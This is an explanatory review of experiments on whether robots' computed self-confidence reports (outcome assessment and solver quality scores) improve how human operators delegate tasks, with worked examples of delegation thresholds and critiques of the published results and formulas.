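# Do robots' reports of their own competence improve how operators rely on them? The human-subject experiments

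## Competence reports, trust and reliance

A competence report is a robot's prediction, given to its operator, of how well it will do a task. The operator is the person who decides whether and how far the robot acts on its own. Engineers have developed these reports mainly for robots that move through uncertain surroundings, such as rovers, delivery vehicles and search robots, whose operators seldom know how the planning software works. Some robots give one report before the task starts and do not update it (an advance report). Others give or revise a report during the task (an in-task report).

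Operators could use the help because they can delegate too much, so that the robot gets stuck or captured on a task beyond its ability, or too little, so that a capable robot stands idle. In a 1997 review of how people use automation, Parasuraman and Riley called overreliance "misuse" and underuse "disuse", terms that are still used. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) gives examples of both. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automatic controllers and lost much of their potential benefit.

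*Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse* (2002) lists among the causes of these errors that operators fail to notice they can choose between automatic and manual control, and that they misjudge the value of one or the other. A competence report can do little about the first problem. It is relevant to the second, but it only gives information about the robot, not about how well the operator would do by hand. The robot's ability is probably the harder of the two to judge unaided. People judge each other's abilities quickly from a little behaviour, but Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations*, argue that this skill does not transfer to machines, whose strengths and failures follow no human pattern.

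### How a robot computes a report

The term "machine self-confidence" goes back to Hutchins, Cummings, Draper and Hughes, who in 2015 proposed a display to alert users to gaps in a system's perception and decision-making. Experts supplied the confidence values by hand, which works only for situations that somebody has foreseen. A group at the University of Colorado Boulder set out to compute the values instead. Its framework, Factorized Machine Self-Confidence, uses information the robot already has from setting up and solving its task. *A Factor-Based Framework for Decision-Making Competency Self-Assessment* (2022) points out that this spares experts from having to rate every possible scenario in advance. In *Factorized Machine Self-Confidence for Decision-Making Agents*, Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues (2018) define self-confidence as an agent's perceived ability to achieve its goals after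 allowing for uncertainty about the world, its own state, and its own reasoning and execution.

The computation starts from a Markov decision process, a standard mathematical model of a task in which actions have uncertain results. The model consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition model and a reward function. The transition model gives the probability of each next state, and this probability depends only on the current state and action, whatever happened earlier. The reward function puts a number on how desirable each state or action is. A planning algorithm then looks for a policy, meaning a rule that picks an action in every state, with the highest expected total reward. (Planners usually give later rewards less weight.)

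The Boulder group's running example is a doughnut truck that must cross a road network while a motorcycle gang hunts it. The delivery experiment, in which supervisors approved or refused trips, used a simplified version. The state is the positions of the truck and the gang, and the actions are moving along the roads or staying put. In one version, the truck earns 1,000 points for reaching its destination, loses 1,000 if the gang catches it, and loses 100 for each step before then.

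Even the best policy may have a poor chance of success. If the gang sits between the truck and its only exit, the optimal plan still ends in capture. The planner's expected total reward is of limited use as a warning, because an average doesn't show the spread of outcomes and because the scale is arbitrary. Multiplying every reward by ten would not change the robot's behavior.

The outcome assessment score addresses this. The software simulates the robot's plan many times, drawing each move from the transition model, and adds up the rewards of each run to produce a distribution $f(z)$ of total rewards $z$. In one illustration with 10,000 runs, the distribution had two humps, one for trips that reached the goal and a slightly larger one for trips that ended in capture. An evaluator, such as the operator or designer, chooses the minimum acceptable total reward, $z^*$. For the truck, $z^* =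 0$ means reaching the destination uncaught within ten steps, because it loses 100 points per step and earns 1,000 on arrival.

The next step compares the runs above the requirement with those below it. The upper partial moment (UPM) is the average amount by which runs exceed $z^*$, where runs that miss it count as zero. The lower partial moment (LPM) is the average shortfall, where runs that meet the requirement count as zero. Israelsen and colleagues take the ratio of the two:

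$$\frac{\text{UPM}}{\text{LPM}} = \frac{\int_{z^*}^{\infty}(z-z^*)\,f(z)\,dz}{\int_{-\infty}^{z^*}(z^*-z)\,f(z)\,dz}$$

The ratio can take any value from zero to infinity, which is awkward to show to anyone, so a second formula squeezes it into a scale from −1 to +1:

$$I_O = \frac{2}{1+e^{-k\log(\text{UPM}/\text{LPM})}}-1 = \frac{\text{UPM}^k-\text{LPM}^k}{\text{UPM}^k+\text{LPM}^k}$$

Here $I_O$ is the outcome assessment. It is +1 if every simulated run beat the requirement, −1 if every run missed it, and 0 if gains and shortfalls balance. The positive constant $k$ sets how steeply the score changes around that balance point. Suppose a robot is equally likely to end 25 points above the requirement or 5 points below it. The upper moment is 12.5 and the lower is 2.5, so their ratio is 5 and, with $k = 1$, the score is 2/3.

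When $k = 1$, the difference between the two moments is the average margin over the requirement, and their sum is the average size of the margin, ignoring its sign. The score is the difference divided by the sum, which an operator could easily mistake for a probability of success. A robot that beats the requirement by 1 point nine times in ten and misses it by 9 points the tenth time scores 0. So does a robot that misses by 1 point nine times in ten and beats the requirement by 9 points once. Israelsen and colleagues acknowledge this ambiguity and describe variants that reduce it. For tasks that can only succeed or fail, they recommend counting how often runs clear the requirement, regardless of the margin. On the same scale, with $k = 1$, a success probability $p$ then gives a score of $2p - 1$, so 80 per cent becomes 0.6.

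*Competency self-assessment for a learning-based autonomous aircraft system* describes another variant, generalized outcome assessment, as a measure of whether a system can meet or exceed outcomes that the user specifies. It sorts results into ranked classes and weights each result by how many ranks it is from the class the user requires. It suits tasks with several goals, where a single reward total would not distinguish, say, a late arrival from a lost vehicle.

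Operators do not usually see the numerical confidence score. McGinley and Ahmed's *Toward Transparent Communication of Machine Self-Confidence for Uncertain Decision-Making* describes an interface that converts scores into steps on a Likert scale, a graded scale used in questionnaires, and shows the operator a phrase such as "good confidence". The phrase is easy to read, but two tasks whose scores fall in the same band get the same phrase, and the operator has to work out what chance of success "good" means.

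The robot may also score low because it lacked the computing power to find a better plan, rather than because the task is hard. Robots cannot compute exact plans for large problems, so they use approximate planners that examine only some possible futures. The solver quality score compares the simulated rewards of such a planner with those of a trusted reference planner that has more time and memory. The reference planner is usually too demanding to run on the robot, so engineers train a statistical model beforehand on solved examples to predict its rewards. The score runs from 0 to 2, and 1 means the two planners do about equally well. In Israelsen and colleagues' simulations, a planner that searched 9 moves ahead did well on a network of 13 junctions, but on a network of 45 junctions, planners that searched 7 and 10 moves ahead did far worse than a reference planner that searched 25.

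Both scores depend on the robot's model of the world being accurate. If the real gang is faster than the simulated one, the simulations will overestimate the robot's chances, and so will the report. The framework has three further factors for such problems: whether the model fits reality, whether the robot has understood what the user wants, and what past experience suggests. Working formulas for these have largely yet to be developed. In the meantime, one can check reports against results, for instance with the Brier score, which averages the squared difference between the predicted probability of success and what happened (1 for success, 0 for failure). A robot that does its job badly can still do well on this measure if it predicts its failures accurately.

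### Trust, reliance and calibration

Trust, in this literature, is the operator's willingness to depend on the robot, and researchers usually measure it by questionnaire. Reliance is what the operator does: letting the robot act, taking control, or calling the task off. Israelsen (2017), in *I can assure you [...] that it's going to be all right*, makes the same distinction. He treats an operator's readiness to rely on a vehicle when the mission is at stake as trust, and approving or rejecting the vehicle's plan as a "trust-related behaviour". A competence report is an example of what he calls an assurance, which is any property or behaviour of a system that raises or lowers trust. An assurance influences the operator's trust but cannot force a decision.

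*Trust in automation. Part II* gives some reason to expect reports of competence in particular to matter. It describes two experiments with a simulated industrial process, in which operators' trust ratings depended mainly on how competent they thought the automation was. Reports should be judged by trust calibration, the match between an operator's trust or reliance and the robot's actual ability on the task at hand. More trust is not always better, because an operator is right to distrust a robot that is poor at the task.

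A report can change trust, reliance or calibration without changing the others. If an operator already approves every trip, reassuring reports may raise the trust rating on the questionnaire while approvals stay the same. If an operator cancels a trip because the robot predicts it will fail, reliance falls for that trip, but trust in the robot may stay the same or even rise because the warning looked honest. A robot that reports good confidence before every task might increase both trust and reliance while making calibration worse. In the delivery experiment, according to McGinley and Ahmed, reports strongly affected operators' scores but had a weaker effect on the trust they expressed.

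Reliance also depends on how good operators think they are at the task, which a robot cannot report. The best-known evidence comes from Lee's 1992 University of Illinois dissertation, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, and from the article of the same title that Lee and Moray published in 1994. Operators ran a simulated pasteurisation plant and could switch between automatic and manual control. They generally used the automation when they trusted it more than their own manual skill, and took over when they trusted it less. Two operators who read the same competence report and believe it equally may therefore rely on the robot differently, whether reasonably or not.

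### When delegation pays

What would a well-calibrated operator do? The general rule is to delegate when the expected value of the robot acting exceeds the expected value of the best alternative, given everything the operator knows. The alternative may be to drive the robot by hand, to wait, or to abandon the task. For a task that either succeeds or fails, let success be worth $G$, let failure cost $L$, let the best alternative be worth $A$, and let $p$ be the probability that the robot succeeds. The operator should delegate when

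$$pG-(1-p)L > A, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad p > \frac{A+L}{G+L}.$$

Suppose success earns 10 points, failure loses 30, and cancelling the task earns nothing. Delegating a task then gains points on average only if the robot's chance of success is above 75 per cent. Suppose the robot succeeds 95 per cent of the time on half its tasks and 65 per cent on the other half, and the operator cannot tell which are which. The robot's average success rate is 80 per cent, so the operator does best to delegate everything, for an average of 2 points a task. If the robot accurately reports its chance of success on each task, the operator can delegate the easy ones, which earn an average of 8 points each, and cancel the hard ones, which would lose an average of 4. This doubles the overall average to 4 points a task.

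The benefit disappears if the robot instead succeeds on 80 per cent of the harder tasks, because these too are then worth delegating, at 2 points each. The report is as accurate as before, but an operator who understands it perfectly makes the same choices as one without it. A report is therefore useful for delegation only if it leads the operator to withhold a task that would otherwise have gone to the robot, or to hand over one that would not.

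The line depends on the operator as well as the robot. If the operator in the last example could earn 4 points a task by hand, the line would rise to 85 per cent. The harder tasks would then fall below it, and the same report would become useful again. Manual skill affects the comparison in the navigation experiment, where operators chose between manual and automatic driving, but not when operators can only approve or refuse.

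The outcome assessment score is positive exactly when the average simulated reward exceeds $z^*$. If the simulation is accurate, its rewards reflect what the operator stands to gain and lose, and $z^*$ equals the value of the best alternative, the operator should delegate when the score is above zero. These conditions are demanding. Israelsen and colleagues say they picked the truck's rewards arbitrarily, for illustration, and the value of an alternative that depends on the operator's skill will differ from one person to the next. When the conditions don't hold, the operator has to learn how high a score justifies delegating.

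Reports have to change the operator's decisions in the right direction. Random reports would also change some decisions, which is a good reason to compare informed reports, computed from the robot's self-assessment, with random ones as well as with no report. Too much caution is also a risk. Parasuraman and Riley observe that disuse commonly follows from false alarms, which often happen because whoever set the threshold ignored how rare the danger was. A robot that expresses low confidence before tasks it then completes would probably teach its operator to ignore the reports or to stop using the robot.

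The experiments therefore need to test for effects on task selection, trust calibration and performance. Task selection concerns whether operators delegate the tasks for which the robot is the better choice and keep the rest. Assessing trust calibration requires comparing what operators say and do with a measure of the robot's actual ability. Performance is what the operator and robot achieve together, measured in completed deliveries, points or time. Better selection should improve performance on average, but how much depends on the stakes and on how far the tasks differ. In a short experiment, luck can hide the improvement, because a trip that the operator was right to approve may still end in capture.

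## The delivery experiment, in which supervisors approved or refused trips

In the larger of the two Boulder online studies, a supervisor looked at each delivery problem and had one choice, to send the robot truck or refuse the trip. Brett Israelsen's 2019 doctoral dissertation, *Algorithmic Assurances and Self-Assessment of Competency Boundaries in Autonomous Systems*, describes the study, as does *Machine Self-confidence in Autonomous Systems via Meta-analysis of Decision Processes* (Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues, 2019). The 255 participants were paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for short online jobs. Each faced 30 delivery problems, for up to 7,650 decisions in all.

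### The task and the groups

For each problem, the supervisor saw a map of a road network showing the truck's starting point and destination and the motorcycle gang's starting point. If the supervisor approved the trip, the planning software took over, and the truck either reached its destination or ran into the gang. The supervisor could not steer the truck, call it back or send it by another route.

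According to the 2025 journal version of *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations*, Israelsen and colleagues made the maps by generating 500 random networks with between 8 and 35 junctions. The probability that the truck moved in its chosen direction varied between networks and could be anything from 0 to 1. When it missed, it ended up at another neighbouring junction. The planner ran 1,000 simulated searches, each looking three moves ahead. The researchers then excluded 159 networks, some because they had more than 2.5 roads per junction, which makes a map hard to take in, and others because the truck began right next to the gang or the destination. They used data from this exercise in the human study.

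Nobody needs a report to judge a truck that starts beside its destination, so excluding such cases concentrates the test on trips where a report might change the supervisor's mind. Excluding the densest networks probably has the opposite effect, because people would find those the hardest to judge by eye.

It also matters whether supervisors knew how reliably the truck steered, but McGinley and Ahmed do not say. In the simulations, rewards generally rose with steering reliability and depended only weakly on the number of junctions. If the screen didn't show the reliability, the map left out an important cause of failure, and a report was valuable partly because it made up for that missing number. Simply displaying the number might also have helped.

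The study had a between-subjects design, so each participant saw only one of four versions of the screen throughout. One group got no report, another saw the outcome assessment, a third saw the solver quality score, and the last saw both. The reports were phrases on a graded scale, and supervisors saw them before deciding, so all were advance reports.

In 2018, Israelsen and colleagues compared solver quality to an athlete's ability, and outcome assessment to the athlete's view of how the game will end. A very able athlete may know that the game is lost, but a poor one may be too naive to see it, in which case the forecast isn't worth much. Similarly, a supervisor can trust the outcome assessment only if solver quality is good, but a bad outlook for the trip is no reason to doubt the solver quality score.

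On this account, the outcome assessment should be more useful than solver quality to a supervisor deciding whether to approve a trip. A good solver-quality report shows only that the planner is sound, which is little help if the gang is on the only road out. Solver quality would mainly show the supervisor when to discount the outcome assessment.

The researchers hypothesized that outcome assessment, solver quality or both would raise supervisors' scores above those of the group without reports, increase the trust they expressed, and let them decide faster. They recorded each participant's score, decision times and answers to a questionnaire about trust. They also used quizzes before the task and surveys afterwards to check whether participants, who had no background in robotics, had understood it.

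### What a report could be worth

A successful trip earned the supervisor 1 point, a capture cost 1 point and a refusal cost 0.25. If the truck succeeds with probability $p$, sending it earns $p-(1-p)=2p-1$ points on average. Sending therefore beats refusing when

$$2p-1>-0.25,\quad\text{that is, when}\quad p>0.375.$$

The line is below 50 per cent, which is lower than most people would guess. Sending the truck on a trip with a 45 per cent chance of success loses 0.1 points on average, while refusing always loses 0.25. A supervisor who approved only the trips that were more likely to succeed than fail would therefore have lost points unnecessarily.

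Suppose that half the problems succeed with probability 0.8 and the other half with probability 0.2. A supervisor who cannot tell them apart does best to approve everything, which earns 0 on average. A supervisor with a perfect report approves the easy half, gaining an average of 0.6 points on each, and refuses the hard half, losing 0.25 on each. That averages 0.175 points a problem, or 5.25 over the 30 problems. The table gives the expected results of several ways of deciding.

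| How the supervisor decides | Deliveries completed | Captures | Refusals | Score over 30 problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves every trip | 15 | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| Refuses every trip | 0 | 0 | 30 | −7.5 |
| Approves the easy half only | 12 | 3 | 15 | 5.25 |
| Tries to pick the easy half, right 60% of the time | 8.4 | 6.6 | 15 | −1.95 |

The supervisor in the last row studies each map and does rather better than chance, but still scores lower than one who approves everything without looking. A supervisor who classifies a fraction $q$ of the problems correctly averages $0.6q-0.425$ points a problem, which is positive only when $q$ is above about 71 per cent. The same threshold applies to a report that the supervisor always follows. A report that labels two in three trips correctly contains real information, but a supervisor in this example would lose points by following it.

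The measured benefit of a report therefore depends on what people do without one. A perfect report adds 5.25 points if they would otherwise approve every trip, and 7.2 if they would otherwise judge the maps by eye and get 60 per cent right.

Luck also affects scores over only 30 problems. In this example, about 1 in 16 supervisors with a perfect report would still finish below zero, and roughly 1 in 8 of those who approved every trip would beat the average score of supervisors with a perfect report. This is a good reason to recruit so many people. If the 255 participants were split equally among the four groups, each group would have about 64, enough for most of the luck to average out.

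Supervisors also had to work out how the truck's confidence related to the points at stake. The simulated truck earned 2,000 for arriving, lost 2,000 if the gang caught it, and lost 200 for each move. If every trip lasts five moves, an arrival totals 1,000 and a capture −3,000. With a required total of zero, the outcome assessment is neutral at a 75 per cent chance of success, because gains and shortfalls then balance. An even chance gives a score of −0.5 (with the steepness constant $k$ equal to 1), which looks like a warning. Under the experiment's scoring, however, the supervisor should send that truck, since sending it earns 0 on average and refusing loses 0.25.

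If the reports used these settings, a supervisor who treated anything below neutral as advice to refuse would have been much too cautious. Supervisors could correct this only by learning from experience what each phrase meant. Those who approved too many trips could see the captures add up, but those who refused too many had less chance to learn, because they couldn't see whether a refused truck would have got through.

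### What the study found

McGinley and Ahmed found that reports had a strong positive effect on the total score, a weaker positive effect on the trust supervisors expressed, and a negligible effect on how long supervisors took to decide.

The effect on scores matters most because it is evidence that the reports improved decisions. Apart from luck, supervisors could raise their scores only by approving better trips or getting closer to the right number of approvals. They could not do it by driving better or by rescuing a truck in trouble.

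The experiment did not support the hypothesis about speed, as it found no difference in time between supervisors with and without reports. A report gives the supervisor something extra to read, and any time it saves in studying the map may be spent interpreting the phrase. The similar times make it less likely that people with reports scored better simply because they spent longer on each problem.

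Israelsen and colleagues interpret the small increase in trust as a sign that supervisors' expectations matched the truck's ability on a hard task, but a small increase could have other causes.

The accounts differ on which reports produced the effects. McGinley and Ahmed attribute the effects to the presence of "either/both" of the scores, which suggests that one report was enough. In 2025, Israelsen and colleagues wrote that supervisors who received both reports did significantly better than those in the other groups and expressed slightly more trust. On a plain reading, the other groups include the two that saw a single report.

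These statements are partly compatible if each report helped and the two together helped more, though each summary would then leave out half of the result. Alternatively, only the group with both reports may have done better, and "either/both" was loose wording. Authorship is no reason to prefer either version. Ahmed is an author of both accounts, McGinley and Ahmed wrote closer to the event, and Israelsen, whose study it was, is the first author of the later one. Neither summary gives the average score in each group, the statistical tests or the effect sizes, so the conflict remains unresolved. The two accounts do support the narrower claim that supervisors who saw both reports did better than those who saw neither.

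If outcome assessment provides nearly all the benefit, a designer can leave out solver quality, along with the reference planner and statistical model it requires. But if supervisors benefit only when they see both, showing outcome assessment alone may not help them.

The way the researchers calculated solver quality may explain how it could help supervisors on its own, even though it concerns the planner rather than the trip. Their statistical model predicted the reference planner's rewards from only two facts about a problem, the number of junctions and the truck's steering reliability. It did not include the positions of the truck, the gang and the destination. An unusually favourable layout would therefore tend to raise the truck's simulated rewards above the prediction and make the planner look better than it was, while a layout with the gang in the way would make the same planner look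 worse. If the experiment's reports came from this model, the solver quality phrase also carried some information about the difficulty of the trip, which supervisors could have used without knowing anything about planners. The simulations fit this explanation loosely, in that successes were most common among problems where both scores were high.

The two accounts also differ in what they count as better performance. McGinley and Ahmed refer to the score, while Israelsen and colleagues describe it as completing more deliveries on average. These measures can move in opposite directions. In the example above, the supervisor who approves everything completes 15 deliveries and scores 0, while the one with a perfect report completes 12 and scores 5.25. A rise in deliveries could mean that supervisors with reports picked better trips, or that they approved more trips of every kind. It could also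 mean that supervisors without reports had been refusing trips they should have approved, and that the reports helped mainly by reassuring people. The numbers of approvals and captures in each group would show which happened.

### What the send-or-refuse choice leaves out

McGinley and Ahmed give two good reasons for restricting supervisors to one decision per problem. The restriction limited other influences on trust, and it made the task easier for non-experts to understand. Every supervisor's only alternative to approving a trip was to refuse it and lose a fixed 0.25 points, so neither their manual skill nor their confidence in that skill could affect the scores.

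The design also makes it possible to judge each decision separately from how the trip turned out. The researchers could simulate each trip many times to estimate its chance of success, then check whether the supervisor had approved trips with a chance above 37.5 per cent and refused those below it. This would measure the quality of delegation more directly than points do, but neither of the two later summaries includes such a figure.

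The experiment's simple design also leaves out much of ordinary supervision. Operators of real robots can often watch a task for a while and step in when it goes wrong, which makes a mistaken approval less serious and an advance report less important. They can also hand over part of a task. In the later navigation study, *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance* (2022), participants could change the robot's level of autonomy and control it themselves. The delivery supervisors also knew exactly what they would lose by refusing a trip, which operators outside an experiment seldom know. The study therefore tests whether people can use a report when the stakes are clear, which is probably the most favourable case for reports.

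Another limitation is that no group received random reports. A phrase such as "good confidence" might have made hesitant supervisors approve more trips regardless of the truck's actual chance of success. Since supervisors lost points for refusing trips, approving more of them could have raised scores by itself.

### The proposed lunar-rover study

In 2020, McGinley and Ahmed proposed a follow-up with a lunar rover in place of the truck. The rover would cross open ground to reach places where it could extract and analyse rock samples. Craters and boulders could trap or damage it, and it could run out of fuel, but nothing would chase it. The supervisor would again decide only whether to send the rover, with the same scoring and a similar questionnaire. The researchers wanted to see whether the earlier findings would hold on a task closer to scientific exploration.

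They also wanted to test a more informative interface. Before deciding, supervisors would be able to see the graph behind the confidence phrase, which shows the total rewards predicted by the rover's simulated runs. The graph would mark several possible minimum requirements, so that supervisors could see how a stricter or looser requirement changes the rover's confidence. The interface would also link points on the graph to the outcomes they represent, drawn as routes on a map of the terrain. The software would log which of these features people used.

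McGinley and Ahmed's main argument for the extra detail is that supervisors might lose less faith in the rover after a failure. If the rover reports low confidence, is sent anyway and gets stuck, a supervisor who had seen that several obstacles lay in the way could blame the terrain. The researchers predicted that the detail would raise scores as well as trust.

A stronger argument for the graph is that it could correct the mismatch between the robot's neutral point and the supervisor's. A phrase like "poor confidence" doesn't show the requirement behind it. A supervisor who can see that the rover is predicted to arrive in half of its runs, and that the low rating comes from a demanding requirement, has enough information to apply the 37.5 per cent rule. The graph would take longer to read, and the extra detail could confuse people unfamiliar with probability distributions. To separate the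 effect of the interface from the effect of the new setting, the study would need a group that supervised the rover with the simple phrases alone.

It is unclear whether anyone ran the lunar study. Israelsen and colleagues did not mention it when they discussed human tests of these reports in 2025, though they named the delivery experiment, a later one that included random reports, and one with physical robots. They also mentioned work with simulated lunar rovers, but there researchers used outcome assessment to guide the rovers' training, not to inform a supervisor.

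## The navigation experiment, in which operators chose manual or automatic driving

In the second Boulder online study, operators could let the robot drive itself, drive it by hand, switch between the two at any time, or give up on the task. Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed (2022) presented the study in *I'm Confident This Will End Poorly* at IROS, a robotics conference, that October. Their symposium paper from March of the same year, *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance*, gives the design and the statistics.

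To address two questions left open by the delivery experiment, the study gave some operators random reports and based the informed reports on outcome assessment alone. Solver quality therefore cannot account for any benefit. It would not have been a useful measure here anyway, because the grid had only about 250 squares and the researchers computed the robot's best policy in advance. Israelsen and colleagues note that solver quality is irrelevant when a problem is small enough to solve exactly.

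### The task

The 155 participants, again Mechanical Turk workers, were 23 to 77 years old, with an average age of 45. They passed a short suitability survey, read instructions that explained the report phrases, took a quiz and practised once. Each then did about eight tasks, in which the robot had to cross the grid from a starting square to a goal.

The map always showed the robot and the goal, but the rest stayed dark until the robot came close enough to sense it. Obstacles blocked the way, and craters ended the task in failure whoever was driving. An operator could drive across debris without trouble, but a robot that drove itself onto debris ended up on a random free square next to it. Away from debris, a robot following its plan moved exactly as intended, so its main danger was presumably debris with a crater beside it. An operator who spotted such a patch in time could take over, drive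 past it and hand control back.

Conlon and colleagues had in mind a ground vehicle that senses its surroundings well but has too poor a radio link to send everything to a distant operator. The simulated robot also had more information than the operator, because the researchers computed its policy from the full layout of each map. Its report therefore gave the operator some information about the ground ahead as well as about the robot. Operators could reasonably take a bad report as a sign that driving manually would be hard too, or that the drive wasn't worth starting.

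### Who got which reports and which robot

Every participant did some tasks without reports and some with them, in random order. Each participant was randomly assigned at the outset to get either informed reports or random ones in the tasks with reports. A random report was one of five phrases, from "very bad" to "very good", each equally likely. The report appeared above the map in a sentence such as "The green robot has good confidence in navigating to the goal" and did not change during the drive.

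Participants were also randomly assigned either a high-performance or a degraded robot. When driving itself, the high-performance robot always followed the best policy. The degraded robot followed it half the time and otherwise picked one of the four directions at random. Because a random pick was sometimes the right one, the degraded robot made the planned move 62.5 per cent of the time. Participants did not know which kind of report or robot they had, and all had practised with a high-performance robot.

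Some informed reports may have been wrong because of how the robot generated them. According to the symposium paper, the robot based each report on 100 simulated drives under its policy, which the paper denotes with the same symbol as the undegraded policy that the high-performance robot followed. If the simulations left out the degraded robot's random moves, its "informed" reports were too optimistic, and roughly half the people who received informed reports would have seen the robot's chances overstated. Pooling them with the others would probably hide part of the benefit of an accurate report. The researchers may have simulated the degraded driving as well, but the paper does not mention it.

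### What each choice earned

Participants earned a base rate in line with the federal minimum wage, plus a bonus that depended on points. They started each task with 5 points and lost 5 for hitting a crater, 3 for aborting, and 0.1 for each manual move. They lost no points for automatic moves, and their score for a task could not fall below 0.

| What the operator does | Points kept |
|---|---|
| Leaves the robot to drive, and it reaches the goal | 5 |
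| Drives 10 moves by hand, leaves the rest to the robot, and it reaches the goal | 4 |
| Drives 20 moves by hand and reaches the goal | 3 |
| Drives 30 moves by hand and reaches the goal | 2 |
| Aborts at once | 2 |
| Loses the robot in a crater | 0 |

If the robot reaches the goal by itself with probability $p$, leaving it alone earns $5p$ points on average. Suppose the operator could instead make the whole trip by hand in 20 moves, without any risk. Automatic driving then pays better when

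$$5p>3,\quad\text{that is, when}\quad p>0.6.$$

Automatic driving is better than aborting when $5p>2$, that is, when the success probability $p$ is above 0.4. Between 0.4 and 0.6, the operator should therefore drive manually rather than abort.

The threshold depends on the length of the manual drive and the operator's skill. The grid was about 30 squares long, and a manual drive of 30 moves leaves only 2 points, the same as aborting immediately. On a drive that long, an operator who was paid partly by results and had other online jobs to do had good reason to abort if the robot looked unlikely to succeed. Someone who reaches the goal in only two out of three manual drives averages 2 points on a 20-move drive, also the same as aborting.

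Operators could do much better by driving manually only through the dangerous part. If that takes 10 moves and the robot can safely do the rest, the operator keeps 4 points. Letting the robot drive the whole trip is then worthwhile only if its chance of success exceeds 80 per cent.

This possibility limits how much a report made before the start can help. Suppose the robot succeeds on its own 95 per cent of the time on half the maps (the easy ones) and 30 per cent on the other half (the hard ones), and a safe manual drive takes 20 moves. An operator who always leaves the robot alone averages 3.125 points. An operator who has a perfect report, and so leaves the robot alone on easy maps and drives by hand on hard ones, averages 3.875. But an operator without any report who leaves the robot alone on easy maps, and takes over for only the 10 dangerous moves on hard ones, averages 4.375. In this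 example, watching the map closely earns more points than following the report. The report should help most the operators who watch less closely, or who react too slowly to stop the robot before it reaches the debris.

### From simulated drives to a phrase

The robot's reward was simpler than the operator's bonus. The robot gained 100 for reaching the goal, lost 100 for falling into a crater, and lost 1 for every move. The researchers set the minimum acceptable total at zero, which in practice separated drives that reached the goal within 100 moves from drives that ended in a crater.

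Take a map on which a successful drive needs 30 moves and a failed one ends in a crater after 15. Success gives a reward of $100-30=70$, and failure gives $-100-15=-115$. If the robot succeeds with probability $p$, the upper partial moment is $70p$ and the lower is $115(1-p)$. They balance when

$$70p=115(1-p),\quad\text{so}\quad p=\frac{115}{185}\approx0.62.$$

At that probability the outcome assessment is zero. With the steepness constant $k=1$, the score for any other probability is

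$$I_O=\frac{70p-115(1-p)}{70p+115(1-p)}=\frac{185p-115}{115-45p}.$$

A robot that succeeds 80 per cent of the time scores about 0.42 on this map, and the operator reads that it has "good" confidence. The next table shows the chances of success that each phrase would cover on the same map, calculated from the phrase's limits.

| Phrase | Score | Chance of success on this map |
|---|---|---|
| very bad | below −0.75 | below 19% |
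| bad | −0.75 to −0.25 | 19% to 50% |
| fair | −0.25 to 0.25 | 50% to 73% |
| good | 0.25 to 0.75 | 73% to 92% |
| very good | above 0.75 | above 92% |

These phrases fit the bonus well if the alternative is a safe manual drive of 20 moves. The operator should choose automatic driving after "good" or "very good" and manual driving after "bad" or "very bad". Only "fair" is ambiguous, because its range includes values above and below 60 per cent. Operators who took the phrases at face value would have made sensible choices, which may not have been true in the delivery experiment.

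The instructions explained "fair" less accurately, as meaning that the robot estimated an equal chance of exceeding or falling short of the user's expectations. On the example map, a robot with an equal chance scores about −0.24, just inside the "fair" band at the end near "bad", because its losses are larger than its gains. The variant of the score that counts only successes would have put an equal chance at the middle of the scale.

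### The printed formula

These calculations use the formula from Israelsen and colleagues' earlier work. The one printed in the symposium paper is different:

$$\text{OA}=\frac{2}{1+e^{\text{UPM}/\text{LPM}}}-1$$

The symposium paper's formula omits the original's minus sign and logarithm, and it cannot produce the full range of scores. The paper also defines the two moments as averages of the reward, whereas the original averages the distance from the requirement. With a requirement of zero, every reward that counts towards the lower moment is negative, so the ratio is never positive. The exponential then never exceeds 1, so the score always lies between 0 and 1, and no robot could report "bad" or "very bad" confidence. A robot certain to end in a crater would score 0 and report "fair". At the balance point, the ratio is −1, which gives a score of 0.46, or "good".

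Israelsen and colleagues define the moments as positive distances, but reading them that way only reverses the problem. The ratio is then never negative, scores run from −1 to 0, and a robot that is nearly certain to succeed reports "very bad" confidence. Restoring the minus sign alone would make scores run from 0 to 1 again. The formula also needs the logarithm, which is negative when shortfalls outweigh gains and positive when gains are larger, so that scores can be negative or positive.

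The results suggest that the formula was misprinted. The analysis of informed reports compares tasks with "very bad", "bad", "good" and "very good" reports, but the printed formula cannot produce both the bad and the good reports under either reading. The software must have used a different formula, most likely the original one. Conlon's project page, *Evaluating the impacts of a priori robot competency assessments on human decision-making*, links to code from the study, which may show which formula was used. Until somebody checks the code, the results for each phrase stand as reported, but the chance of success that each phrase represents is less certain.

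The list of phrases leaves out "fair", so apparently no informed report contained it. Every map seems to have been either fairly easy or fairly hard for a robot that drove well. This made the reports easier to use than they would be on tasks with many borderline cases, where operators would often have to decide what to do about a lukewarm report.

### Fewer failures, more aborted tasks

Conlon and colleagues compared the outcomes of 904 tasks, some with informed reports and some with none. Operators with informed reports lost significantly fewer robots in craters ($\chi^2=19.8$, $p<.0001$) and aborted more tasks. If every participant did four tasks without reports, these made up about 620 of the 904, and roughly 71 people did the other 284 or so with informed reports. The comparison therefore includes the no-report tasks of participants whose other tasks came with random reports.

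The researchers describe the effect of the reports as moderate, with a Cramér's V of 0.22 on a scale from 0 (no association) to 1. The printed chi-square and number of tasks give a lower value, about 0.15. The same calculation for the robot's driving gives about 0.36, close to the paper's 0.35, so the discrepancy is specific to the reports. Good reports helped, but task outcomes depended far more on how well the robot drove.

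Fewer failures does not necessarily mean that more robots reached the goal. The chi-square test covers all three outcomes together, so the rise in aborts contributes to it. Suppose that without reports 65 per cent of tasks succeeded, 30 per cent failed and 5 per cent were aborted, and that with informed reports the figures were 65, 22 and 13. For groups of the size estimated above, these invented figures would give a chi-square of about 21, slightly larger than the published one, even though the success rate had not changed. The published statistic is therefore compatible with operators mostly aborting trips that would otherwise have ended in a crater.

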